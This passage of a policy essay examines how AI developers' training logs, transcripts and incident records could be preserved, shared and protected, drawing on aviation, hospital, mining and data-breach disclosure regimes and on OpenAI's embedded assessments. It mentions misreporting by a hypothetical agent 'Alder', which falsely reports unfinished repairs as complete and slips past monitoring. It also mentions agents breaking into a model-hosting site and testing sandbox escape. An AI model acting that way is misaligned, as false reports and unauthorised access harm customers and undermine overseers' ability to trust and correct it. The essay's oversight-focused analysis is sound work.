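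Pseudonymisation replaces names and other identifiers with codes. It helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can still recover sensitive information from pseudonymised data. In the missing-drawings case, the developer could replace the manager's name with "User 4821". The transcript would still name the building under construction, and anyone who knew which firm had designed it could probably identify the manager. Removing the file names would protect the manager better, but investigators would no longer know what Alder had deleted.

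A developer can also delete a customer's text even though nobody may change the log. One way is to keep the text in separate storage and put only its hash in the Merkle tree, so that deleting the text doesn't break the proofs for other entries. The developer should add a random secret value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value too. Otherwise, someone could work out a short item, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility.

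### What a preservation rule should specify

A rule that only tells developers to keep "complete and accurate logs" would be hard to enforce, because nobody could easily tell whether a log was complete. Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone checks a claim about an agent: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and how the auditor will decide. A preservation rule could use the same approach:

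- List the records that developers must keep, and name a second source for checking that each type is complete. For training runs, this could be the scheduler's records.
- Require a time, a run number, a model version and a responsible person or agent on every entry, in a common format.
- Keep AI agents and the staff they work for from editing the stored record. Corrections should be new entries that leave the old ones visible.
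- Require a daily deposit of the log's root with an outside party.
- Make developers record known gaps, including crashes and lost files, with the cause if they know it.
- Set separate retention periods for research logs, checkpoints and customer transcripts, because their costs and privacy risks differ.

The rule should also require a test of whether developers can find the records they keep. Once a year, a regulator could choose ten training runs at random from the scheduler's records and give the developer two days to produce the matching log entries, settings and proofs. If the developer could find the records for only seven runs, it would have time to fix the problem before an investigator needed the missing records.

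## Who should see the records, and would developers write less down?

No single recipient suits every development record. Publication lets the most people check a developer's claims but also reveals the most information, while an investigator can read nearly everything if few others see it. Evidence supports the fear that legal exposure makes companies write less, and it is strongest for analyses written after something has gone wrong. This gives lawmakers a reason to protect some reports, but not the underlying logs.

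### Publication, filing and access on request

Take the entry in Alder's research log for the March reward change, with the new setting, the reason for it and a colleague's objection.

If the developer publishes the entry, customers can compare it with the company's claims about honesty, and scientists elsewhere can test whether similar rewards make other models pass off unfinished work as finished. A competitor can also copy the reward. If the entry mentions that monitoring missed half of Alder's false reports, attackers learn that too, and the developer can't take the information back.

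If the developer files the entry confidentially, a regulator can compare it with filings from other companies and might notice that three of them made the same change. But the public has to trust the regulator to read the filings and act on them, and an office that holds every leading developer's secrets is an obvious target for spies.

An investigator can read the entry alongside the transcripts and checkpoints on the developer's own machines, so the developer has to hand over very little. But the investigator may arrive only after the harm has occurred, and everyone else depends on what the investigator is allowed to publish.

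| Recipient | What outsiders can check | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The developer's claims, using whatever it published | Competitors copy methods; attackers learn about weaknesses; summaries become vague |
| A regulator | Little directly; the regulator can compare companies and follow changes over time | Theft from a central store; filings that nobody reads |
| An investigator, on request | The investigator's conclusions and any evidence that survives redaction | Disputes about scope; misuse of sensitive access; no scrutiny before an incident |

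Trade secrets usually lose value with age. A competitor would pay more for last month's training settings than for those of a model the developer has already replaced, so a law could allow a delay of a year or two before publication. Security details need a different rule, because a hole in a sandbox stays useful to attackers until it is repaired. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw if it has a fixed end.

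Redactions also do less harm when the developer marks what it removed. An entry such as "Reward changed in March; one objection raised; details withheld" would keep the method confidential, and a court or regulator would still know what to ask for.

### Would staff write less down?

In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. If the customer sued over Alder's false report that a repair was complete, their lawyer would want the colleague's objection more than almost any other document, because it suggests that the developer knew about the risk. Staff who foresee this might raise their worries by phone, or send them through a lawyer in the hope that attorney-client privilege, which protects requests for legal advice, will keep them out of court.

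An essay from the AI Incident Database uses this problem to explain why companies have not shared incidents as its founders hoped. Cataloguing an incident documents harm, which someone suing for damages has to prove. The essay cites a jury's March 2026 verdict against Meta as an example. A closer example for AI developers came in November, when California sued OpenAI and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

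Companies do respond to this kind of pressure. In August 2024, the judge in the US antitrust case over Google's search business found that the company had trained employees to avoid certain words and to copy lawyers into emails. Google also deleted many internal chats after 24 hours by default, and kept that default until 2023, more than two years after the government sued. The judge criticised the practice but did not punish Google for it.

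In computer security, lawyers have often controlled breach investigations to keep the results privileged, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people for the paper, including lawyers, insurers and breach investigators. Some lawyers told investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a final report, and others limited which of the victim's staff could read the findings. The people who had to repair the system could therefore learn less about how it had failed.

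Interviews can't show how many reports companies would have written without the threat of lawsuits, and Google's habits came from antitrust cases. Still, both examples concern the kind of writing an AI investigator would most want. Legal exposure is unlikely to make the developer keep many fewer of Alder's configuration files or loss charts, because it needs them to train the model. But it could easily lead people to write down fewer of the reasons, objections and analyses that they record by choice.

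A creation duty would make it an offence to leave the reason blank. But an engineer could comply by writing "changed reward to improve task completion", which is true but from which an investigator would learn nothing about the objection. Regulators can check whether an entry exists much more easily than whether it is candid.

Openness does not always lead to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims may have been falling for other reasons, and offering patients money goes beyond keeping honest records. Still, the result suggests that lawyers can overestimate the legal risk of candour.

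### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the pilots at TWA.

The FAA set up a safety reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic who writes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gets back the part of the form with their name on it, as proof of filing. NASA removes identifying details before it adds the report to a database that anyone can search.

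The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the person reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no recent violations. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with names attached.

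TinyFish, a company that makes AI agents, writes that the system has received more than a million reports without revealing anyone's identity. That suggests many people trust the system, but it doesn't show how many would have reported even without that protection, or how often the problems occur, since people choose what to report.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment in most cases. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to 980 in the law's first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international aviation working group. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the whole increase can't be attributed to immunity.

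In an AI version, a waiver of government penalties would not protect a company from lawsuits over an incident, whereas pilots mostly fear for their own licences. Removing names would also work less well, because there are only a handful of leading developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. Anyone who follows the news could identify the company behind an anonymous report about hundreds of agents breaking into a model-hosting site.

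The exclusion of accidents also matters. Under similar terms, OpenAI might have received protection for reporting in May that agents were leaving notes on its package server, but not for reporting the breach itself. That distinction seems sensible, because an early report could have helped prevent the breach.

### Privilege for patient-safety reports

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to approved patient safety organisations, which look for patterns across many hospitals. With narrow exceptions, neither a patient's lawyer nor a court can then obtain the analysis.

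The privilege does not cover medical charts, bills or other original records, and a hospital can't protect an existing document by sending in a copy. In 2019, the US health department's inspector general reported that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with one of these organisations. Most of those hospitals said the feedback had helped prevent further errors, though that is their opinion, not a measurement of harm to patients.

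In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use the privilege to withhold incident reports that state law already required. AI developers would face the same conflict if one law required them to write a root cause analysis and another made it privileged.

For Alder, a rule on this model would protect the analysis the developer wrote after the failed repair, but not the colleague's objection, which is an original record. The colleague would therefore have as much reason to stay quiet in March as before. A law could instead protect staff by stopping the developer from firing or penalising them for what they write in the log. The customer could still use the objection in court, but the colleague would have less to fear from writing it.

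### What a safe harbour can cost

A safe harbour limits how others can use information that someone reports in good faith. If lawmakers make it too broad, a developer could put its most damaging documents into a report and then claim that nobody may use them. The architecture firm that lost its drawings might then be unable to show that the developer knew about the risks of the speed bonus. A regulator that read the same warning in report after report might be unable to fine the developer for ignoring it.

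In its comments on OpenAI's June blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sees liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the blueprint's other obligations.

The aviation and hospital rules suggest how to draft something narrower:

- Protect the report and the analysis written for it, but leave transcripts, settings, checkpoints and research logs available to courts.
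- Reduce or waive regulatory penalties without touching victims' claims for compensation.
- Exclude deliberate violations, false reports and serious harm.
- Require the developer to report within days and to preserve the underlying records, so that it can't ask for protection after deleting the evidence.

Each limit on a safe harbour also weakens the incentive to report. Waiving a $1 million fine won't reassure a company facing a billion-dollar claim, so a narrow safe harbour would probably bring in more reports of near misses than of disasters.

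GovAI, which also wants developers to preserve specified data, has proposed a safe harbour pilot. A trial makes sense because no one knows how AI companies would respond. Organisers could count reports before and after protection began, then compare them with an independent source such as security alerts. If companies filed many more reports about trivial faults but none about the important alerts, the pilot would have failed despite the higher total.

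Outside researchers need a different kind of protection. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that people who find flaws in other companies' models lack legal protection, and offers wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research. This protection takes no evidence away from victims, because it covers the person who found the flaw and leaves the developer's liability unchanged.

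### SAFE, a sharing scheme without immunity

The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for comment on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the drafters included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. They want a neutral body to collect incidents and near misses confidentially, look for safeguards that keep failing, and publish tests and guidance that other companies can use.

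Members would have to notify an affected organisation immediately. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would have 72 hours to warn customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report to the exchange, and 30 days to publish preliminary findings, with some qualifications. A member would have to report an incident even if its agent had believed it was in a simulation.

SAFE specifies nine categories of evidence to preserve. Those TinyFish lists include prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals, all of which describe the agent's run rather than its training.

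The draft offers no immunity. TinyFish quotes it as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand evidence that a company preserved to help others learn. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) also found no formal safe harbour, and reported that the alliance is relying on the security industry's existing habit of sharing information about threats.

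That habit may not carry over to AI developers. A company that shares details of an attack usually describes what someone else did to it, whereas an AI developer reporting to SAFE would often describe what its own agent did to another company. A 2015 US law also helped the habit develop by protecting companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats.

SAFE's backers compare it to NASA's reporting system, and Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder. These are separate parts of aviation safety. NASA collects voluntary written reports and removes the names, while accident investigators read flight recorders and publish the airline's name. SAFE would ask companies for records as detailed as a flight recorder's without giving them the protections that NASA's system offers.

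But the lack of immunity also has a benefit, because a company in Hugging Face's position would keep its right to sue under this draft. Hugging Face helped draft SAFE and was a victim of the July breach. Lawmakers could add a narrow privilege for the exchange's own analyses without taking that right away. The alliance can't create that privilege itself, because a private agreement doesn't bind courts or regulators.

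### What OpenAI's assessors may see and say

Private agreements can give outsiders access to records that no law yet requires developers to disclose. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards. The organisations' terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
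| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, code and data; reinforcement learning runs with rewards; approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
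| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety documents | A report on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, in less specific terms | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR and Apollo can now examine OpenAI's training runs directly, which is more access than outsiders had before. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. The August inquiry into the Hugging Face breach did not cover training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access includes the rewards from training runs and the models' written reasoning where available.

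OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. The company can also redact the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

The terms are stricter for conversations with employees. According to the newsletter thezvi, Apollo can publish something based on what an employee said only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a colleague had warned against a reward, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, but it would need other evidence to report the warning itself. A dated entry in a research log could provide that evidence if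 Apollo had access to the log and OpenAI did not redact the entry.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week visit. Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. Transluce will publish which of its access requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on an unreleased model.

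The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, doubts that the nonprofit exercises enough independent oversight. But it also cites testimony that the committee has twice formally requested that a model be delayed, so its members may well act on findings that are not made public.

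Critics mostly compare the agreements with Sam Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

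OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not already approved. thezvi partly defends OpenAI, saying that it accepted credible assessors and valuable questions without being forced to. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also considers the projects a reasonable first step.

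The critics are right that these terms fall short of the promise. Slack messages matter especially because they may contain explanations that staff leave out of formal records. But if staff know that outsiders are reading Slack, they may voice their doubts by phone instead. OpenAI's staff may already be cautious. The company recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the August inquiry, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. thezvi thinks the firings may have a chilling effect on others, whether or not they were justified.

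By 4 December, Nightingale's researchers were warning that limited access could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, Apollo's agreement at least allows it to tell readers which questions it couldn't answer and why.

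## Have disclosure mandates made other industries safer?

Some disclosure mandates have made industries safer, according to the better studies. After a US law required companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, injuries at those mines fell by about 13% compared with other mines. But a famous result about restaurant hygiene grades did not hold up when it was reanalyzed, and publishing the death rates of heart surgeons' patients seems to have harmed patients. Most of this research concerns information that companies gave to the public or to the people affected. Very little of it tests the effect of requiring companies to keep internal records such as a research log.

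### Comparing mines that had to disclose with mines that did not

Suppose a state makes some mines disclose their accidents, and injuries at those mines fall from 20 per 1,000 workers to 14. The rule may have caused the drop, but injuries might have fallen anyway because of better machinery. Researchers therefore compare these mines with similar ones that the rule did not cover.

| Injuries per 1,000 workers | Before | After | Change |
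|---|---|---|---|
| Mines that had to disclose | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Mines that did not | 18 | 15 | −3 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −3 |

Injuries fell by 3 per 1,000 in the group without the rule, so researchers attribute only the other 3 to the rule. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two groups can start with different injury rates, but the method assumes that those rates would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they usually check whether the rates changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

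*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016 working paper; published in a journal in 2017) applied the method to real mines. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. It required companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths at their mines. They also had four business days to announce any imminent-danger order from an inspector.

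The federal mine inspectorate already published this information on its website, so any effect came from putting it where more people would see it.

Christensen and colleagues used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't. Their injury analysis covered 2,168 mines in the first group and 8,321 in the second, and counted only injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work. These injuries fell by about 13% in the first group relative to the second, or roughly one fewer injury a year for every 500 full-time workers. Four versions of the calculation gave reductions of 12% to 16%, all statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a result so large.

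Citations per hour of inspection also fell, by 11%. Less serious citations, which companies did not have to publish, fell too. This is evidence against the explanation that inspectors just went easier on companies that now had to publish their citations.

Safety improved, but coal mines in the disclosing group produced about 7% less coal per hour of work, a loss that Christensen and colleagues valued at 0.9% of revenue.

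The disaster itself could be the cause, if public anger put more pressure on publicly traded companies than on private owners. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 mine-safety law that also followed a deadly accident but applied to every mine. Publicly traded companies and private owners responded similarly to that law, which makes this explanation less likely.

Investors seem to have provided some of the pressure. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its share price fell by an average of 0.41% over two days, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Before the law, share prices did not clearly react when the same kind of order appeared only on the inspectorate's website. Because executives have to certify their company's financial reports, the law also brought the safety record to their attention every quarter.

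### Publicity for violations

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, adopted a national policy of publicly naming companies that broke them. If a company's fines reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, OSHA would normally send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. It did not tell companies about these cut-offs.

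In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied how publicity about one company affects others. A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but it is more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson therefore compared what inspectors later found at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of companies fined just above or just below a cut-off between those amounts.

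Inspections found an average of 2.3 violations near companies just below the cut-off and 0.40 fewer near companies just above it. But OSHA did not follow its rule consistently, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. To estimate the effect of an actual press release, Johnson essentially divided 0.40 by 0.24, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations, a fall of 73%.

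The estimated reduction in violations has a standard error (a measure of how much an estimate would vary by chance) of 0.64, so the true reduction could plausibly be as small as 0.4 violations or large enough to eliminate nearly all of them. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) repeats Johnson's claim that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. That comparison depends on which workplaces the calculation includes. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017) put the number at 40 or more and said this was probably too low because it ignored workplaces further away.

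The earlier version also covered inspections that OSHA opened because a worker had died or several had been hospitalized. Over three years, there were 47% fewer of these inspections near companies above the cut-off than near companies below it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, so the evidence on injuries is weaker than the evidence on violations.

Johnson found that violations fell where unions were strong, but he found no improvement where they were weak. He suggests that workers used the news to demand safer conditions, and that employers improved safety to avoid those demands.

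Drinking water provides another encouraging result. Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations of safety standards. Larger suppliers have to mail it to customers, while smaller ones can often publish it in a newspaper. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the requirement led larger suppliers to reduce total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

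Fewer violations don't necessarily mean cleaner water. In 2009 Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe published another paper, about a bacteria rule that allowed up to 5% of a large supplier's monthly samples to test positive. A supplier with 3 positive samples out of 50 broke the rule, but it could comply by taking 10 more clean samples. They found evidence that Massachusetts suppliers were doing this. A study that counts violations is therefore less convincing than one that counts illnesses, though the finding doesn't show that the annual reports encouraged the practice.

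### Telling people that a company lost their data

By the end of 2009, 45 US states had passed laws requiring companies to tell people when someone might have stolen their personal data. The states acted at different times, so researchers could compare states with a law to states without one yet. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) made this comparison using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009.

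Their published estimate was a 6.1% reduction, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016). A prepublication version gave 5.7%. But in 2008, with data only up to 2006, the same researchers found no statistically significant effect, according to an abstract in the mailing-list post *Research paper on data breaches and identity theft*. The additional years of data may have allowed them to detect a small effect that was always there. Still, a result that appears only after a few more years of data deserves less confidence than one that appears throughout.

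The complaints are also an imperfect measure. In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 56% of victims did not know how the thief had obtained their information.

A newer study suggests that the effect of data breach notification laws depends on who must be notified. Aniket Kesari of New York University compared states with these laws to combinations of other states weighted to match their earlier trends. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced identity theft reports by about 10%. The basic duty to disclose and letting victims sue each had only a small effect.

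One reason may be that customers don't leave after a breach. Lawmakers expected companies to protect data better for fear of losing business. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers left Home Depot, a US home improvement chain, after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014.

The breach affected every Home Depot store, so Hydari and colleagues had no unaffected stores to use for comparison. Instead, they compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, where angry customers could easily switch, with 114 stores that had no Lowe's that close. They used debit card payments through one large bank and found no sign that sales at the stores near a Lowe's fell relative to the others.

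The study's sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 16%. Its count of customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any drop in shopping that was equal across both groups of stores. The study weakens the theory that customers punish companies, but it covers only one breach and doesn't test whether lawsuits or regulators have more effect.

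### Restaurant grades and surgeons' death rates

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene letter grade in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and reported in 2003 that grading had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Advocates of disclosure cited the result for years.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis in 2019 with better data, and the effect did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced grades, so illness there was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. When Ho and his colleagues applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

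The equivalent in the mine example above would be a freak accident that raised the first group's starting rate from 17 to 20. Without the accident, the injury rate in both groups would have fallen by 3, and the estimated effect of the rule would be zero.

Restaurants' inspection scores rose in Los Angeles, but that doesn't prove that kitchens became cleaner. Christensen and colleagues point out that, in Jin and Leslie's data, inspectors became more likely to give scores just above a grade boundary once the public could see the grades.

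Disclosure has a worse record in heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. In New York, the death rate after these operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But surgeons can also lower their death rates by refusing to operate on the patients most likely to die, and no adjustment captures everything a surgeon can see.

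In a 2003 paper, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite avoided this problem by including elderly heart attack patients who did not have surgery. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states. After the two states started publishing death rates, surgery shifted towards healthier patients. The reports helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall, care cost more and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients.

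In a survey of Pennsylvania heart surgeons published in 1996, 63% said the state's public reports on patient death rates had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

### Why reported incidents can rise as safety improves

Suppose companies have 100 data breaches a year and disclose 20 of them. A new law makes them disclose most breaches, and they also improve their security. The next year they have 80 breaches and disclose 60. The official count has tripled, although the number of breaches has fallen by a fifth.

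Romanosky and colleagues saw reported breaches increase as states adopted notification laws. They decided that the count was a poor measure of the laws' effect and used identity theft complaints instead, because victims file those whether or not a company discloses anything. The jump in confidential reports from Danish air traffic controllers is ambiguous in the same way, since it could reflect more incidents or more reporting.

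Reported harm can also fall without any real improvement. US factories have to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, but they mostly estimate the amounts themselves. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared these reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always match the reductions companies claimed. Christensen and colleagues left minor injuries out of their mine study because workers who earn bonuses for a good safety record may not report them.

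Inspection data can also be misleading. If publicity makes the most dangerous workplaces safer, they have fewer accidents, so OSHA has less reason to inspect them. This changes which workplaces it inspects, and the average number of violations it finds could rise or fall as a result. Johnson therefore repeated his analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and the results were similar.

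A count of incidents is more useful when researchers know what share of incidents people report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. A similar estimate for AI would need a source other than developers' reports. If victims and outside researchers knew of 40 incidents in a year, and developers had reported 30 of them, the estimated reporting rate would be 75%. The real rate would probably be lower, because developers may be more likely to report incidents that outsiders already know about.

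### Who acts on the information?

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, examines 18 transparency policies and concludes that disclosure works when it fits into decisions people already make. Users have to notice the information, understand it and act on it. The organisation that disclosed it then has to notice their response and improve what the policy was meant to improve.

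| What companies or professionals disclosed | Who could act on it | What seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Investors and executives | Some funds sold shares, and mines became safer |
| Workplace violations | Workers | Other employers improved where unions were strong |
| Drinking-water violations | Customers, who could complain but rarely switch supplier | Violations fell; the effect on health is unknown |
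| Data breaches | Customers and regulators | Few customers seem to have left Home Depot; regulators may have had more effect |
| Restaurant grades | Diners | Diners responded, but there is no good evidence that fewer people fell ill |
| Surgeons' death rates | Patients and the doctors who refer them | Surgeons avoided the sickest patients |

This account explains some of the pattern well. The press releases Johnson studied contained the same kind of information everywhere, but they had an effect only where workers had enough power to use it. The heart surgery reports led surgeons to turn patients away rather than improve, because turning patients away was easier.

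This account explains the restaurant results less well. Diners understood the grades easily, and Jin and Leslie found that restaurants' income became more sensitive to their hygiene scores. Fung, Graham and Weil considered restaurant grading one of the clearest successes, but they wrote before the reanalysis. Perhaps inspection scores measure many things that have little to do with illness. The account is also easy to fit to known results, because researchers can always find a step to blame for a failure. It is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a law before it passes.

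Most of Alder's customers would never read a research log entry about the reward change in March, and few could judge whether the change was sensible, but an investigator, a regulator or a safety researcher could. The mine study and Kesari's result give some reason to think that information works better when it reaches people with the expertise and power to respond, although neither involved anything as technical as a training run.

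### Can these results tell us much about AI development records?

There is much less evidence about disclosing how a developer reached a result, as a research log does, than about disclosing the result itself, such as a mine's injury rate. Another section of the Dodd-Frank Act made companies investigate whether minerals in their products had helped finance war in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, noted that few empirical studies had tested whether such duties put pressure on companies.

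Hydraulic fracturing, in which companies pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas, is one of the closer parallels. Many US states began requiring companies to disclose the chemicals in the fluid, with exceptions for trade secrets. Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon reported in 2023 that nearby water became cleaner afterwards and that companies used fewer toxic chemicals. The researchers could measure the water independently, so companies could not have produced the improvement in water quality just by changing what they reported. But the disclosures were public, and local residents and campaigners could use them to put pressure on the companies.

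There is also some evidence on records that stay inside a company. In the 1990s, 14 US states had rules requiring factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to plan how to reduce pollution. In Massachusetts, a factory keeps its plan and sends the state only a summary. Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 factories and found that releases of toxic chemicals fell further where these rules applied. This result gives some support to requiring AI developers to write down the reasons for training decisions, because planning may have led factory managers to make changes. However, the study relied on the factories' own estimates of their pollution. The rules also required factories to look for ways to improve, whereas a developer could comply with a record-keeping law by accurately logging a bad decision.

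Whether anyone checks the records matters too. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly selected some factories for a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. In 2013 they reported that auditors under the new system were more truthful and that the factories polluted less. The random selection of factories makes this stronger evidence than most of the other studies provide, although it is about audits more than disclosure.

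Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that laws on AI training data often don't require the information needed to achieve their stated goals. They also point out that outsiders can seldom tell from a finished model whether a description of its training data is accurate. This makes AI records harder to check than reports on tap water, because customers have no equivalent of a laboratory water test to show that a developer left out a dataset.

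Developers might also respond as the surgeons did. If a law made them publish how often a model deceived its testers, they could choose easier tests or stop running the ones that produced embarrassing results. A requirement to record every evaluation, including abandoned ones, would make these changes easier to detect, but it could also discourage staff from running difficult tests at all. None of these studies shows which effect would be larger.

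Even a good law would be hard to evaluate, because serious AI incidents are rare. If there were ten in the year before a law and two in the year after, the fall would barely be statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. If there were three in the second year, the figure would be 9%, and researchers could not confidently rule out luck. To be likely to detect a 13% reduction, like the one in the mines, they would need about 1,600 incidents in total, and more if they had to allow for trends in a comparison group.

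A comparison group would also be hard to find. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and a law in California or the EU can change how a company works everywhere. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold has far too few developers near it to compare those on either side, though it somewhat resembles OSHA's cut-off for press releases. AI systems also change so quickly that the models a law covers may be much more dangerous than those that came before it, even if developers are taking more care.

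Researchers could learn more from events that happen more often, such as agents trying to leave a sandbox. The same outside tester would need to measure these the same way before and after the law, for example as attempts per 10,000 test runs, so that researchers don't mistake a change in reporting for a change in behaviour. Lawmakers could also phase in a record-keeping duty, choosing at random which developers of similar size must comply first. With so few companies the result would still be imprecise, but it would be better than comparing the number of incidents before and after every developer had to comply.

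## Have disclosure duties changed what AI developers do?

Disclosure laws have made AI developers publish documents that some would probably not have written otherwise, though much of what they published is too general for outsiders to use. There is no good evidence yet that the laws have made developers train or test their models more safely. The biggest public changes in conduct in 2026 followed the agent incidents, not a new legal duty.

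A developer can obey a disclosure law without informing anyone, and even an informative disclosure may not change what the developer does. Alder's developer, for example, could post a vague summary of its training data on time and then train its next model the same way as before.

### What developers published

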